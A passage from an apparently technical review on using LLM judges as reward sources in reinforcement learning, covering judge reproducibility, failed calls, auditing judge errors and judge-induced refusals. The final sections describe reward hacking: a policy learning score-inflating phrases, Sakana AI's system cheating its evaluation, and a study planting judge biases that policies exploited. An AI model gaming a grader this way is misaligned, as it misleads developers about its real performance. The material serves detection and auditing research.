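Rate limits cap the number of requests a customer can send in a given time. Mistral's limit forced Zhu and Zhang to leave 1.5 seconds between requests. At that pace, judging the hypothetical run of 76,800 rollouts from the earlier size estimate would take 32 hours. A different limit can also change the training result, because more or fewer judge calls may fail. Readers often cannot reconstruct how close the original run came to its limit. Two of the providers sent no information about limits with their responses, and Zhu and Zhang had to abandon one day's test after 238 calls because they misjudged a quota.

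More readers can afford the judge than one might expect. If it processes 20,000 tokens for each of the 76,800 rollouts, the total is about 1.5 billion tokens, which would cost about $3,100 at an assumed price of $2 per million. This excludes the cost of the GPUs that train the policy. The judge's cost also depends considerably on its design. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, a simple judge built on GPT-5-mini used 3,500 tokens per rollout and agreed with human labels 90.8 per cent of the time. A more elaborate judge on the same model used 21,900 tokens per rollout and agreed 90.6 per cent of the time.

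### One hundred identical requests

Zhu and Zhang tested repeatability when the model is still available, its name includes a date and the provider accepts every setting. They originally wanted a model that could read a partly finished solution to an arithmetic problem and estimate whether it would end up correct, and they decided in advance how stable this observer had to be. It failed their stability tests twice, and the failures became the subject of the paper.

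In the main test, the judge ranked ten candidate solutions to an arithmetic problem by quality. The judge was a Qwen model on a shared commercial server, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 such requests, then sent them again at least 24 hours later, after checking by hash that the requests were byte-for-byte identical. All 100 requests received a valid answer, and the provider reported the same model name both times. But only 78 of the 100 rankings were identical, fewer than the 99 that Zhu and Zhang had required.

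To check whether the provider had changed something overnight, Zhu and Zhang sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days, which gave ten sets of answers. Two sets from the same day agreed on a median of 80.5 per cent of the rankings, and two sets from different days agreed on 80.0 per cent. Waiting overnight made no measurable difference, because the judge's rankings already varied that much within an afternoon. A second round over five days gave 81.5 per cent for the same day and 81.0 per cent for different days. One of the five days was less stable, at 78 per cent, and nothing Zhu and Zhang had recorded beforehand would have identified it.

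Zhu and Zhang then sent the requests to four providers, again five times a day on two days. They also checked whether stability could be predicted from the "fingerprint" that some providers return with each response, a code that is supposed to identify the server's configuration.

| Model | Identical rankings within a day (median) | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash | 87.9% | The same value throughout |
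| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 85.0% | 19 different values in one day |
| qwen3.7-plus-2026-05-26 | 77.5% | Always empty |
| mistral-small-2603 | 74.0% | Always empty |

For all four, answers from different days agreed as often as answers from the same day, to within half a percentage point. The fingerprint did not predict whether an answer would repeat. DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, but about one in eight of its rankings did. With GPT-4.1, two answers with the same fingerprint matched slightly less often (85.4 per cent) than two with different fingerprints (88.4 per cent). So even if every recorded field in a log stays constant, that is not evidence that the judge would give the same verdicts again.

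The likely cause is that batch size affects rounding, but outsiders cannot see how a provider batches requests. Zhu and Zhang do not claim to have identified the cause on commercial servers.

### How hard the task was

These figures overstate the problem for most training runs. A ranking of ten candidates contains 45 pairs, and it counts as changed if a single pair of neighbours swaps places. One such swap was the only difference in 11 of the 22 rankings that changed in the first test. In the same replays, 98.6 per cent of all pairs kept their order. The top choice stayed the same 95 per cent of the time, which is the relevant figure if a training program rewards only the best candidate.

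The candidates were also unusually close in quality. In an earlier test from the same project, with four candidates per problem, about 84 per cent of the problems had candidates that were all correct or all wrong, so there was nothing to rank. The judge's estimates of the probability that a solution was correct typically differed by about 0.0000000003 between the two closest candidates for a problem. When Zhu and Zhang repeated a question, the estimate typically moved by only 0.007, but that was enough to reverse such close candidates. The repeated rankings had a median correlation of 0.40.

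Rankings were steadier when the differences were clear. In a later test, Zhu and Zhang put one correct solution among nine with deliberate arithmetic errors and asked for the ranking four times within minutes. Of 765 comparisons between the correct solution and a wrong one, 19 (2.5 per cent) changed during the four passes. Telling a correct solution from a wrong one is closer to the yes-or-no verdicts that many agents receive in training, but Zhu and Zhang did not test verdicts on agent rollouts, and verdicts on long transcripts with ambiguous outcomes might be less stable.

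### Three levels of identity

Zhu and Zhang define three levels for how firmly researchers can identify the model behind a result. They propose that researchers report this level, as they already report the model's temperature and seed.

| Level | What the developer can identify | What a repeat can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A model name | How that server behaved during the original test |
| L1 | A snapshot or deployment that the provider has fixed | The same weights, but not the same output |
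| L2 | The developer's own copy of the weights, with a hash, deterministic kernels and fixed hardware and software | Much closer agreement on a quiet server, which the developer must still verify |

A commercial judge can reach L1 at best. Zhu and Zhang class their own main tests as L0, even though the model's name contained a date. The DeepSeek result is good evidence that a dated snapshot does not make results repeatable, although many careful developers assume it does, because the fingerprint stayed constant and even named the build.

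They also tested L2 by running an open-weight judge on their own server with batch-invariant kernels and sending it the same 100 requests. With no other traffic, 98.7 per cent of the well-formed rankings matched between passes. With eight other streams of requests running at the same time, the figure fell to 89.3 per cent, close to DeepSeek's result on a shared server. If malformed answers count as disagreements, the two figures are 92.8 and 83.0 per cent.

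This is surprising, since batch-invariant kernels should make the results independent of load, as they did for Xin and colleagues. Zhu and Zhang tested one model on one set of software, and their record omits the graphics driver's version, so the fault may lie in that installation rather than in the method. But the result under load is the one that matters for training, because a judge receives hundreds of rollouts at once at the end of each iteration. A developer who hosts a judge should test it at that load before promising that anyone can repeat its verdicts.

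### What one changed verdict does to training

In the earlier example, a search agent attempted one question four times and received rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which gave advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Suppose someone repeats the run and the only difference is that the judge rejects the second answer. The rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the advantages become about +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The update now reinforces the first answer much more strongly, penalizes the last two less, and discourages the second instead of encouraging it.

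Such a change soon becomes likely, even with a steady judge. Assume for illustration that 2 per cent of verdicts flip when someone sends the request again, and that the flips are independent. The chance that at least one of 64 verdicts flips is

1 − 0.98^64 ≈ 0.73

A repeat of a run with 64 verdicts per iteration would therefore probably differ from the original in the first iteration, and would have only a 2 per cent chance of matching it through three. Even if the judge flipped one verdict in a thousand, there would be a 94 per cent chance of at least one flip among 2,880 verdicts. A 90 per cent chance of no flips would require a flip rate of no more than about one verdict in 27,000.

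Noise in graded scores can distort the advantages even when no verdict flips. Suppose four equally good rollouts should all earn 0.90, but the judge gives one of them 0.91. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that rollout an advantage of +1.73 and the other three −0.58 each, the same as if it had succeeded and they had failed. The comparison of rating scales and yes-or-no criteria suggested that graded scores can help training by breaking ties, but some of the differences that break ties are only noise.

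The effect of a changed verdict depends on the training algorithm. Kovrigin and colleagues used REINFORCE++, which compares each reward with the whole batch and not only with other attempts at the same task. One changed verdict would shift all 64 advantages a little rather than a few of them a lot. The change could still be large for the script concerned, which earns 0.95 if GPT-4.1 predicts five import problems but 0 if a second call predicts that the script will stop with an error. The program also made five passes over each batch, so it would have used the changed reward five times.

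Changes in the judge's verdicts do not make the training invalid. Random flips add noise to the rewards, much as a different seed changes the rollouts, and a replicator can deal with both by running the training several times. A systematic change is more serious. If a provider replaces the judge with a successor that accepts more wrong answers, every new run will learn from the more lenient judge, and extra seeds will not restore the original conditions.

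### What stored verdicts can replace

No provider can withdraw a saved verdict, so readers of a full log can always recompute the rewards and advantages.

Stored verdicts can support exact re-execution if the policy, the tools and the training software are all deterministic. The repeated run will then send the judge the same requests as the original. The program can look up each request in the file and use the saved verdict, so the run can finish even if the judge no longer exists. The file must include failed calls and retries, because they affected the rewards too.

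The method stops working as soon as the policy writes something new. Suppose the shop's agent originally wrote "I can offer you store credit", and in a new run it writes "I can offer store credit". The meaning is the same, but the request to the judge is different, so the file has no verdict for it. With a new seed, another learning rate or a small change to the reward formula, soon none of the rollouts will be in the file.

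How often the file covers a new rollout depends on what the judge receives. If the judge receives only the question, the reference answer and a short final answer, many new rollouts will end in an answer that the file already contains. If it receives the whole transcript, almost none will match. Using saved verdicts for some rollouts and a newer judge for the rest can mix two scoring standards in one group. If the old judge gives good answers 0.9 and the new one gives them 0.7, four equally good rollouts could earn 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. GRPO would then assign them advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1 based on which judge scored each rollout.

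Some developers avoid part of the problem by asking the judge about facts that many rollouts share. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to choose among 50,011 software tools and to run several at once where possible. Before training, they had three models vote on whether one tool depends on another, with GPT-5.1 breaking ties, which produced a map with 147,503 links. During training, a program compares the agent's plan with this map without calling a model, and the stored labels apply to any new plan that uses the same tools. But the program also scales the reward for the plan by a score for the final answer, and a live model can supply that score. The stored map covers only the part of the reward that doesn't depend on the agent's wording.

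Shah's tool replays an agent's run to find which step caused a failure. It saves each model output, treats the model as the one part it cannot reproduce, and reports how often a new call to the model leads to the same action. A developer could cheaply measure and publish a similar match rate for a judge. Zhu and Zhang's second set of 100 requests cost 0.30 yuan, about four US cents, although requests with long agent transcripts would cost more.

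### Asking the judge more than once

A developer can also call the judge several times for each rollout and take the majority verdict or the average score. This reduces random variation if the judge only occasionally departs from its usual verdict on a rollout. Suppose it departs on 1 per cent of calls, whatever the rollout, so that two single calls disagree about 2 per cent of the time. Two majorities of three calls would disagree only about 0.06 per cent of the time, and the chance that two sets of 64 verdicts differ somewhere would fall from 73 to about 4 per cent. For 2,880 verdicts, the chance would still be about 82 per cent. Majorities of five would reduce that to about 6 per cent, at five times the price of single calls.

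These figures rest on an optimistic assumption, because flips tend to cluster in close cases. Suppose the judge always gives the same verdict on 96 per cent of rollouts and accepts each of the other 4 per cent half the time. Two single calls again disagree on 2 per cent of verdicts, but so do two majority votes, whether each uses three, five or 99 calls. Zhu and Zhang met this problem with their near-tied solutions. They simulated up to 500 samples per question, or 748,000 calls in all, and the rankings did not reach the required stability in any of 500 trials. Averaging worked better for the ten-candidate rankings. In another simulation, based on the disagreements they had measured, two combined rankings matched exactly 94 per cent of the time with three calls each and 98 per cent with five.

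Repeated calls also help with training, because averaging the verdicts gives a close case a reward near 0.5 instead of 0 or 1. The developer must decide the number of calls and how to combine the verdicts before the run, and log every answer. Calling again only when a verdict looks wrong would let the developer choose the rewards. Repeated calls don't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

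### Open-weight judges as substitutes

An open-weight judge avoids most of these obstacles. Nobody can withdraw weights that readers have already downloaded, an alias cannot switch to a different version, and the developer controls the temperature, the seed and the reasoning mode. Shah found that a local model with a fixed seed reproduces its outputs exactly when it handles one request at a time.

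Lushtaku and colleagues found that the open-weight gemma-4-31b-it and the commercial gemini-3.1-flash agreed equally well with human preferences between pairs of chat answers. Both had a Cohen's kappa of 0.17, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The open model cost $0.25 per thousand verdicts and the commercial one $0.47. A kappa of 0.17 is low, partly because people themselves disagree about such answers, so the result is evidence that the open judge is as good as the commercial one but not that either is good.

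*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* gives more direct evidence, since the researchers trained agents with both commercial and open-weight judges. Every run started from the same 7-billion-parameter model for operating a phone and used GRPO with identical settings, so only the source of the reward differed. The judges were two commercial models and the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-72B, all with the same prompt. A fourth reward came from a program that checks the state of the phone. This program also scored the final tests, so no model judge tested the agents it had helped train.

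| Source of the reward | Agreement with human labels | Share of "success" verdicts that were right | Agent's best success rate, easy tasks | Agent's success rate, all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 94.6% | 98.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

The agent trained with the open-weight judge, Qwen2.5-VL, came last, 5.5 points behind the one trained with GPT-5-mini on the easy tasks but only 2.7 behind the one trained with GPT-5.2. The 2.7-point gap is weak evidence because it depends on choosing the best checkpoint of each run. At the final checkpoint, the two agents tied on the full set of tasks. With three seeds, the gap could also be chance. Qwen2.5-VL is older than the two GPT models, and the study did not train with a newer open-weight judge.

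The kind of error may matter as much as the number. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate overall, but Qwen more often accepted failed attempts, such as those where the agent had completed only part of the task or ignored a condition like "nearest". GRPO then reinforces these failures. GPT-5.2 more often rejected successful attempts, which wastes good examples but rewards fewer bad ones. A developer can make a lenient judge stricter by combining several judging methods. When GPT-5-mini judged attempts using six methods, requiring three approvals meant that 90.0 per cent of accepted attempts had succeeded and 93.3 per cent of successful attempts were accepted. Requiring five approvals raised the first figure to 95.1 per cent but lowered the second to 67.4 per cent. The same voting should be possible with an open-weight judge, though the study reports these figures only for GPT-5-mini.

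The largest gap in the table is between the program and all three judges. Where a developer can write a reliable check, it gives better rewards than any of these models and is the easiest to repeat. Where that isn't possible, using an open-weight judge may lower performance by a few points, but others can repeat the run much more closely. A developer who keeps the commercial judge can prepare for its withdrawal by having an open-weight judge score the same logged rollouts while both are available. Later readers would then know how much the two judges differ, and on which kinds of rollout.

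## What re-scoring the logged verdicts shows about the judge

Stored verdicts cannot replace a withdrawn judge in a new run, but an outsider can use them to find out how good the judge was. The work requires the log, some human labelling and perhaps a second model. It makes sense to do the cheap checks first:

1. Search every verdict for plain faults, such as failed calls and rewards for empty answers.
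2. Count how often rollouts of the same task received the same reward.
3. Draw a random sample from each combination of score and task type, and have people label it without seeing the verdicts.
4. Estimate how often the judge accepted bad work (false acceptance) and rejected good work (false rejection).
5. Compare the verdicts with those of other judges, and check the reference answers.
6. Replace the wrong verdicts and recompute the rewards and advantages.

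### Winners with nothing in them

Even a simple text search can find serious errors. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents train GPT-2-XL, an old 1.5-billion-parameter model, as a chatbot. The supplied training script generated eight answers to each prompt, held a tournament between them with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as judge, and trained the model on the winner.

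The judge occasionally chose an answer that was empty or contained only punctuation. Training on these winners taught the model to write more such answers. Before training, the model won 61.5 per cent of its comparisons with two fixed opponents. The first trained checkpoints that the two agents tested won only 12.6 and 44.3 per cent. The remedy was to discard any winner with fewer than three letters. One agent had this advice in its files from the start and still had the problem.

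Each agent made only one run, so the exact size of the drop means little. But choosing an empty answer as the winner is an error whatever happens afterwards, and a reader could find every case by searching the log for winning answers with fewer than three letters.

### When the judge gives no verdict

A failed judge call can create a training signal where there should be none, for example when three of four rollouts succeed and the judge call for the fourth fails.

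| Treatment of the failed call | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as zero | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| Counts as missing | 1, 1, 1, none | 0, 0, 0, none |

If the failed call counts as 0, it causes the entire update from this group. When the reward scale includes negative values, the failure can even reinforce the unjudged rollout. For example, with three rewards of −1 and a failed call scored as 0, the unjudged rollout gets an advantage of +1.73.

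Random judge failures mostly add noise, but failures often have a cause. If long rollouts exceed the judge's input limit more often than short ones, scoring failures as zero penalizes length, even though the reward formula contains no length penalty. A reader can check for this by comparing the lengths of rollouts with and without a verdict.

Masters and colleagues found that the Verifiers library turned reward errors into zeros. According to its documentation, a reward function returns a plain number for a single rollout. A developer can still record failures by adding a metric with a weight of zero, which the library tracks without changing the reward. According to Verifiers' *Judge Rubric*, reward functions can also read the judge's model name, prompt template and sampling settings, so a developer could log these with each verdict.

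Hugging Face's TRL trainer allows a reward function to return None for a sample, as its source code in *grpo_trainer.py* shows. The trainer then leaves that function out and, according to the documentation, sums the remaining rewards. The feature is meant for training on several tasks, where some reward functions apply only to some samples.

This doesn't fully protect a run whose reward has several parts. Suppose the judge gives three rollouts 0.9 each and a length penalty takes off 0.05, for a total of 0.85. The judge call for the fourth rollout fails and returns None, but the length penalty still applies, so its total is −0.05. Its advantage is −1.73, the same as if the failed call had counted as zero. A developer who uses only the judge's score as the reward should test this case too, because in common numerical libraries a sum that skips missing values returns zero when all the values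 are missing. The safest approach is to repeat the call and, if it fails again, explicitly remove the rollout from the group and log the removal.

The judge may also give an answer that the program can't read. Masters and colleagues found that the evaluation library OpenAI Evals gives some invalid verdicts a fixed score, while Inspect AI, a similar library, shows the error for each sample by default. AWS's *Rubric Based Judge*, the documentation for a commercial evaluation tool, shows that the tool reports the rates of ties and inference errors in the same output as the score.

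Logging the judge's raw response is the best protection against parsing errors. If a judge writes "The agent needed 3 turns. Score: 0.2" and the parser takes the first number, the recorded score is 3. A reader who has the raw responses can correct such errors by running a better parser over the whole log.

### Ties and uniform groups

Some signs of trouble are visible in the rewards alone. Zhang and colleagues define the tie rate as the share of pairs of rollouts within a group that have identical rewards, averaged over groups. They define the uniformity rate as the share of groups in which every rollout has the same reward.

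In the example, six of eight rollouts receive a reward of 0.8, one receives 0.6 and one receives 0. Eight rollouts form 28 pairs, and the six equal rewards form 15 tied pairs, so the tie rate is 15/28, or 53.6 per cent. GRPO can learn from this group because two rewards differ from the rest, but it cannot distinguish between the six tied rollouts.

A reader can compute both rates from the group identifiers and rewards alone, provided the log includes the groups the program discarded. A high uniformity rate on one type of task can mean that the policy always succeeds, always fails, or that the judge accepts everything. The reader can usually tell which by reading a few of those rollouts.

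Rewards can be wrong even when the tie rate is low. In the comparison of ratings with true-or-false verdicts described earlier, the judge GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with ratings in all four settings, yet the policies trained on its ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. The evidence is modest because only three of the eight differences exceeded the standard deviations of both policies' scores. The policies were also small models that answered medical and scientific questions without tools.

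The judge's accuracy still matters. When the judge assessed all of a rubric's criteria in one call instead of one at a time, it was less accurate in seven of eight settings, and all eight had more uniform groups. The resulting policies scored higher in only 6 of 16 comparisons. The smaller of the two judges also became more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. An auditor can check for this leniency by computing the acceptance rate at each position in the rubric.

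The order of the judge's output also affected training. In 12 of 16 settings, policies did best when the judge gave its verdict before its reasons. The drawback for an auditor is that reasons given after a verdict cannot have influenced it. They may point to a real fault in the rollout, but they are weak evidence of why the judge reached its verdict.

### A labelled sample with a confidence interval

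To measure the judge's errors, the auditor needs independent labels. Suppose the shop's agent from earlier sections was trained on 76,800 rollouts, each with a yes-or-no verdict, and a tenth of them concerned refunds. The judge accepted 50,000 rollouts, or 65.1 per cent of the total. The auditor divides the log into four parts, called strata, and draws 100 rollouts at random from each.

| Stratum | Rollouts in the log | Correct in the sample of 100 | Estimated correct rollouts |
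|---|---|---|---|
| Other requests, accepted | 44,000 | 92 | 40,480 |
| Other requests, rejected | 25,120 | 12 | 3,014 |
| Refunds, accepted | 6,000 | 40 | 2,400 |
| Refunds, rejected | 1,680 | 10 | 168 |

The estimated success rate is the sum of the last column divided by 76,800, or 60.0 per cent. Its standard error is

√( Σ w_j² × p_j(1 − p_j) / n_j )

where w_j is the stratum's share of the log, p_j is the share of correct rollouts in its sample and n_j is the sample size. This gives 1.9 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 56.2 to 63.7 per cent. The judge's figure of 65.1 lies outside it, which is good evidence that the judge was too lenient.

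The breakdown by task is more useful because it shows that refunds, a tenth of the log, produced half of the judge's false acceptances (about 3,600, against 3,520 for all other rollouts). The judge accepted about 70 per cent of the wrong refund rollouts but only 14 per cent of the other wrong rollouts. Among the refunds it accepted, 60 per cent were wrong, with an interval from 50 to 69 per cent by Wilson's formula, which works better than the simple formula for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses a logit transformation for the same purpose.

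A simple random sample of 400 rollouts would have contained only about 31 accepted refunds and nine rejected ones. Stratifying gives the auditor enough of both. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) presents this method for outputs grouped by a model's reported confidence. That confidence can be inaccurate because it only determines the groups, while random sampling and correct weighting make the estimate valid. A judge's scores can also define the groups, even if the judge is bad.

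Once the auditor knows the error rates, a formula can correct the judge's average on other rollouts:

true rate = (acceptance rate − F) / (1 − F − R)

Here F is the share of wrong rollouts the judge accepts, and R is the share of correct ones it rejects. In the example, F is 0.232 and R is 0.069, and the formula recovers 0.600 from 0.651. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation to adjust the threshold of a statistical test. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), researchers typically publish the judge's average, which is generally biased, without an interval.

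The formula fails if the error rates change. If refunds became more common, F would rise even though the judge treated each request as before, so the auditor should correct each task type separately. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from a judge, and includes a stratified version of this method. The error rates may also change as the policy learns what the judge rewards, so labels from the first iterations may not apply to the last ones.

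The auditor should also spread the labels across many tasks. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, a strict judge's false rejections clustered by question, with a correlation of about 0.53 between its verdicts on different correct answers to the same question. At that correlation, 200 correct answers, eight for each of 25 questions, give roughly as much information about false rejections as 42 correct answers to separate questions.

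Human labels contain errors too. The same study used a strong model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to decide which answers were correct, and had three crowd workers check each of 200 items without seeing any grader's verdict. The workers agreed with the model on 93.1 per cent of the 189 items they could settle (interval 88.6 to 95.9), but they agreed only moderately with each other. Agent rollouts are longer and often ambiguous, so an auditor should expect more disagreement and publish it.

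### Eleven rejected capitals

A judge's errors can do lasting damage even when they are too few to affect these averages much. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Liang Yue and Eric Vance trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. Across 814 runs, they compared commercial and open-weight judges, an answer key and graders with errors they had inserted by hand.

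One judge, Qwen3.5-9B, gave the probability that an answer was correct. With a threshold of 0.5, it passed about half of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and Llama learned to answer nearly every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold to about 0.98, so that the judge accepted roughly 35 per cent of answers. The judge then rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it had given that answer a probability of 0.96.

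Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama had answered twelve correctly before training, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After 120 iterations, Llama refused to answer 98 per cent of 187 new questions about former states whose capitals it could name before training, compared with 1 per cent of 65 questions about present-day states. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama still gave the right capital for 94 per cent of the questions it had refused.

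For example, suppose that in one group Llama answers "Rome" seven times and "I don't know" once. If the judge rejects "Rome", the rewards are seven zeros and one 0.5, which gives "I don't know" an advantage of +2.65 and each "Rome" an advantage of −0.38. If the judge accepts "Rome", the signs reverse.

To test whether these verdicts caused the loss, Yue and Vance repeated the training with edited verdicts. They took the judge's rejections at a more lenient threshold, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and copied them onto the training questions. They then set only the verdicts on the twelve former-state answers by hand. With all twelve accepted, Llama refused an average of 5 per cent of the new former-state capitals (0, 1 and 13 per cent in three runs). With all twelve rejected, it refused 90 per cent (93, 100 and 79). This is strong evidence that the twelve verdicts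 caused the loss, because nearly everything else stayed the same and the refusal rates in the two sets of runs were far apart.

With the strict threshold, the trained Llama model also refused 95 per cent of the new questions about the capitals of former states that its judge would have accepted. Testing the judge on new questions would therefore underestimate the damage.

### Why accuracy and a vote of judges missed the loss

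Developers normally monitor how often a model answers correctly and how often it abstains. Neither rate revealed the problem, because strict judges changed which questions the models refused, with little effect on how many. Across all new questions, models trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100, compared with 26.6 for models that abstained equally often but learned from an answer key with random rejections.

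Only 11 of the 750 ordinary test questions were about former-state capitals that Llama could answer, so losing all of them would lower accuracy by 1.5 points. In the controlled test, the average reward fell from 74.1 to 71.4 points when the twelve answers were rejected. That drop is smaller than the spread among the three runs with accepted answers, so a developer could easily mistake it for chance.

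With the live Qwen judge and the more lenient threshold, Llama refused 42 per cent of the former-state capital questions. The usual figures still looked like success, because it gave a third as many wrong answers as with the default threshold and earned nearly the same reward. The refusal rate ranged from 10 to 68 per cent across the five runs, so a developer who trained only once might have seen little of the damage or most of it.

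Adding more judges did not help. Yue and Vance combined five by majority vote and made the vote equally strict. The vote was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still rejected ten of Llama's twelve correct answers, and Llama then refused 95 per cent of the former-state capitals. The judges often rejected the same correct answers. On one dataset, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 per cent of the time. A looser vote would have rejected only four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance did not train with it.

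This weakens the case for treating other models' verdicts as correct, a common shortcut in audits. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct label. A second judge helps choose which verdicts people should examine, since a disagreement means that at least one judge is wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right.

### Finding the pattern in a log

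An outsider could have found the rejected capitals from a few fields of the trace log described earlier.

| Field | What it adds |
|---|---|
| observation | The question, which the reader can sort by kind |
| action | The answer, and whether the rollouts of one question agree |
| judge_score | The 0.96 for "Rome", a sign that the judge was strict and not ignorant |
| reward | The rejection itself |
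| reward_code | The threshold that turned 0.96 into a rejection |
| iteration | Whether the answer came before or after the model learned to refuse |

The reader would then count how often the judge rejected answers that the model gave consistently, which needs no labels. Of the answers that the untrained Llama gave in at least 31 of 32 samples, 92 per cent were right. The judges rejected 39 to 46 per cent of these consistent answers overall, and 75 per cent of those about former states. A log with eight rollouts per question gives a rougher measure of consistency, but anyone can download the untrained model and generate more samples.

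Sorting by the dataset's own categories would not have revealed the problem with former states. Those questions were in "Capital", the category where the judges appeared to perform best. They rejected only 18 per cent of Llama's consistent answers there, the smallest share in any category, because most of the questions concerned familiar countries. An auditor has to read the rejected answers, or have a model group them by subject, and look for what they have in common.

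A random sample of 750 verdicts would probably not have led an auditor to the twelve questions about former states. These questions made up 1.6 per cent of the run's tasks, so a sample from its 30,720 rollouts would include about twelve rollouts on them. At the start of training, the strict judge rejected 56 per cent of Llama's correct answers, so the sample would also include about 350 false rejections in all. Eleven rejections on questions about former states would not stand out among these unless the auditor already suspected that kind of question.

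In a larger run, a sample of this size would have a 47 per cent chance of missing a kind of task that makes up one rollout in a thousand. It is better to count rejections by subject across the whole log and use human labels only for the subjects that look unusual.

This method has also worked beyond capitals, on questions of the form "In what country is X?", where the judges had also rejected many correct answers. Models trained with strict judges refused 83 per cent of new questions of this kind whose answers Llama had known. The figure was 42 per cent after equally strict random rejections and 3 per cent after training with the answer key. But all this evidence comes from short factual questions without tools. When Yue and Vance looked for the same pattern in the judges' verdicts on open-ended requests, the rejections did not concentrate in any category, so they trained no models on that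 task. No one has yet tested whether agents inherit such blind spots from their judges.

### When the reference answer is wrong

A reference answer can cause the same kind of harm as a judge. The answer key for NQ-open, a set of questions from Google searches, lists only short accepted answers. It rejected 37 to 39 per cent of the answers that Yue and Vance counted as right, compared with 4 to 13 per cent on their other two datasets. The true figure may be slightly lower, because crowd workers confirmed only 44 of 52 answers that the key had rejected and the auditing model had accepted.

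These false rejections occurred on all kinds of question, and the models learned to refuse in general. Llama abstained on 70 per cent of new questions and scored lower than before training. The other model, Qwen2.5-7B, replied "I don't know" to everything in four of six runs. Even when the researchers blocked that reply, it answered only 4 per cent correctly, compared with 26 per cent before training, so training in these runs had destroyed knowledge as well as teaching the model to refuse.

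To find wrong references in a log, a reader can look for tasks where several rollouts reach the same answer and the judge rejects them all. Either the policy repeats a mistake or the reference is wrong, and a person who checks the facts can usually tell which.

A reference answer can also go out of date. In the refund record shown earlier, the judge rewarded a refund 41 days after delivery, although the limit was 30 days. Suppose the shop had extended its limit to 45 days, and the developer had updated the agent's instructions but not the reference answers. The refund would then be correct, and the three refusals that matched the reference would be wrong. The logged rewards and advantages would be the same whether or not the limit had changed, so an auditor must check the reference against the rules that applied when the agent acted.

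## Can outsiders find reward hacking in training logs?

Outsiders can often detect reward hacking from a training log, but they need rollouts from many iterations. The policy learns to write whatever the judge wrongly rewards, so the judge's mistake becomes more common as training continues. This differs from the case where a judge wrongly rejected the capitals of former states, because the policy had done nothing to cause that mistake.

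Suppose the shop's agent ends 2 per cent of its replies with "Your request is now fully resolved" at iteration 50 and 90 per cent at iteration 400, and replies with that sentence score higher than similar replies without it. The policy has then probably learned that the sentence raises the judge's score. A reader has to compare early replies with late ones to see this, because in any single reply the sentence looks polite and may even be true.

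Outsiders have caught AI systems cheating a test. In February 2025, Sakana AI published programs for graphics processors that an AI system had written, and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the programs, and that some were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. Sakana apologised in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The system used evolutionary search, not reinforcement learning. Its programs were also easier to check than most replies scored by a model judge, because anyone can run a program and time it, while most of those replies have no such test.

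### A judge with a planted weakness

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when hacking began, so nobody can say whether a detector found the right moment. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by giving a judge a known bias. In their training environment, called CHERRL, the policy's reward is

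proxy reward = clean reward + 0.5 × b

Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter policy on two sets of tasks, general instructions and health questions. Each run used one of four favoured features: certain words, a warm closing phrase, praise of the answer itself, or a rigid three-part format. The clean reward is the score that the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B gives an answer under a rubric. The same model also checks for the favoured feature, and b is 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if not.

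The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. In the other two, it never learned to use warm closings on the instruction tasks or the three-part format on the health questions, probably because it seldom wrote them by chance. Hacking also lowered scores on a separate test of instruction following, where a policy trained with the clean reward scored 33.3 and the three that had hacked scored between 23.7 and 27.3.

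Two measures determine when hacking began. The reward gap, G, is the average difference between the proxy and clean rewards in one iteration. The two rewards differ only by the bonus, so G is half the share of answers that received it. A gap of 0.10 means that 20 per cent did. Shortcut prevalence, M, is the percentage of top-scoring answers (0.99 or more) that contain the feature, as detected by fixed text patterns. An answer with a clean reward of only 0.5 reaches this group if it earns the bonus.

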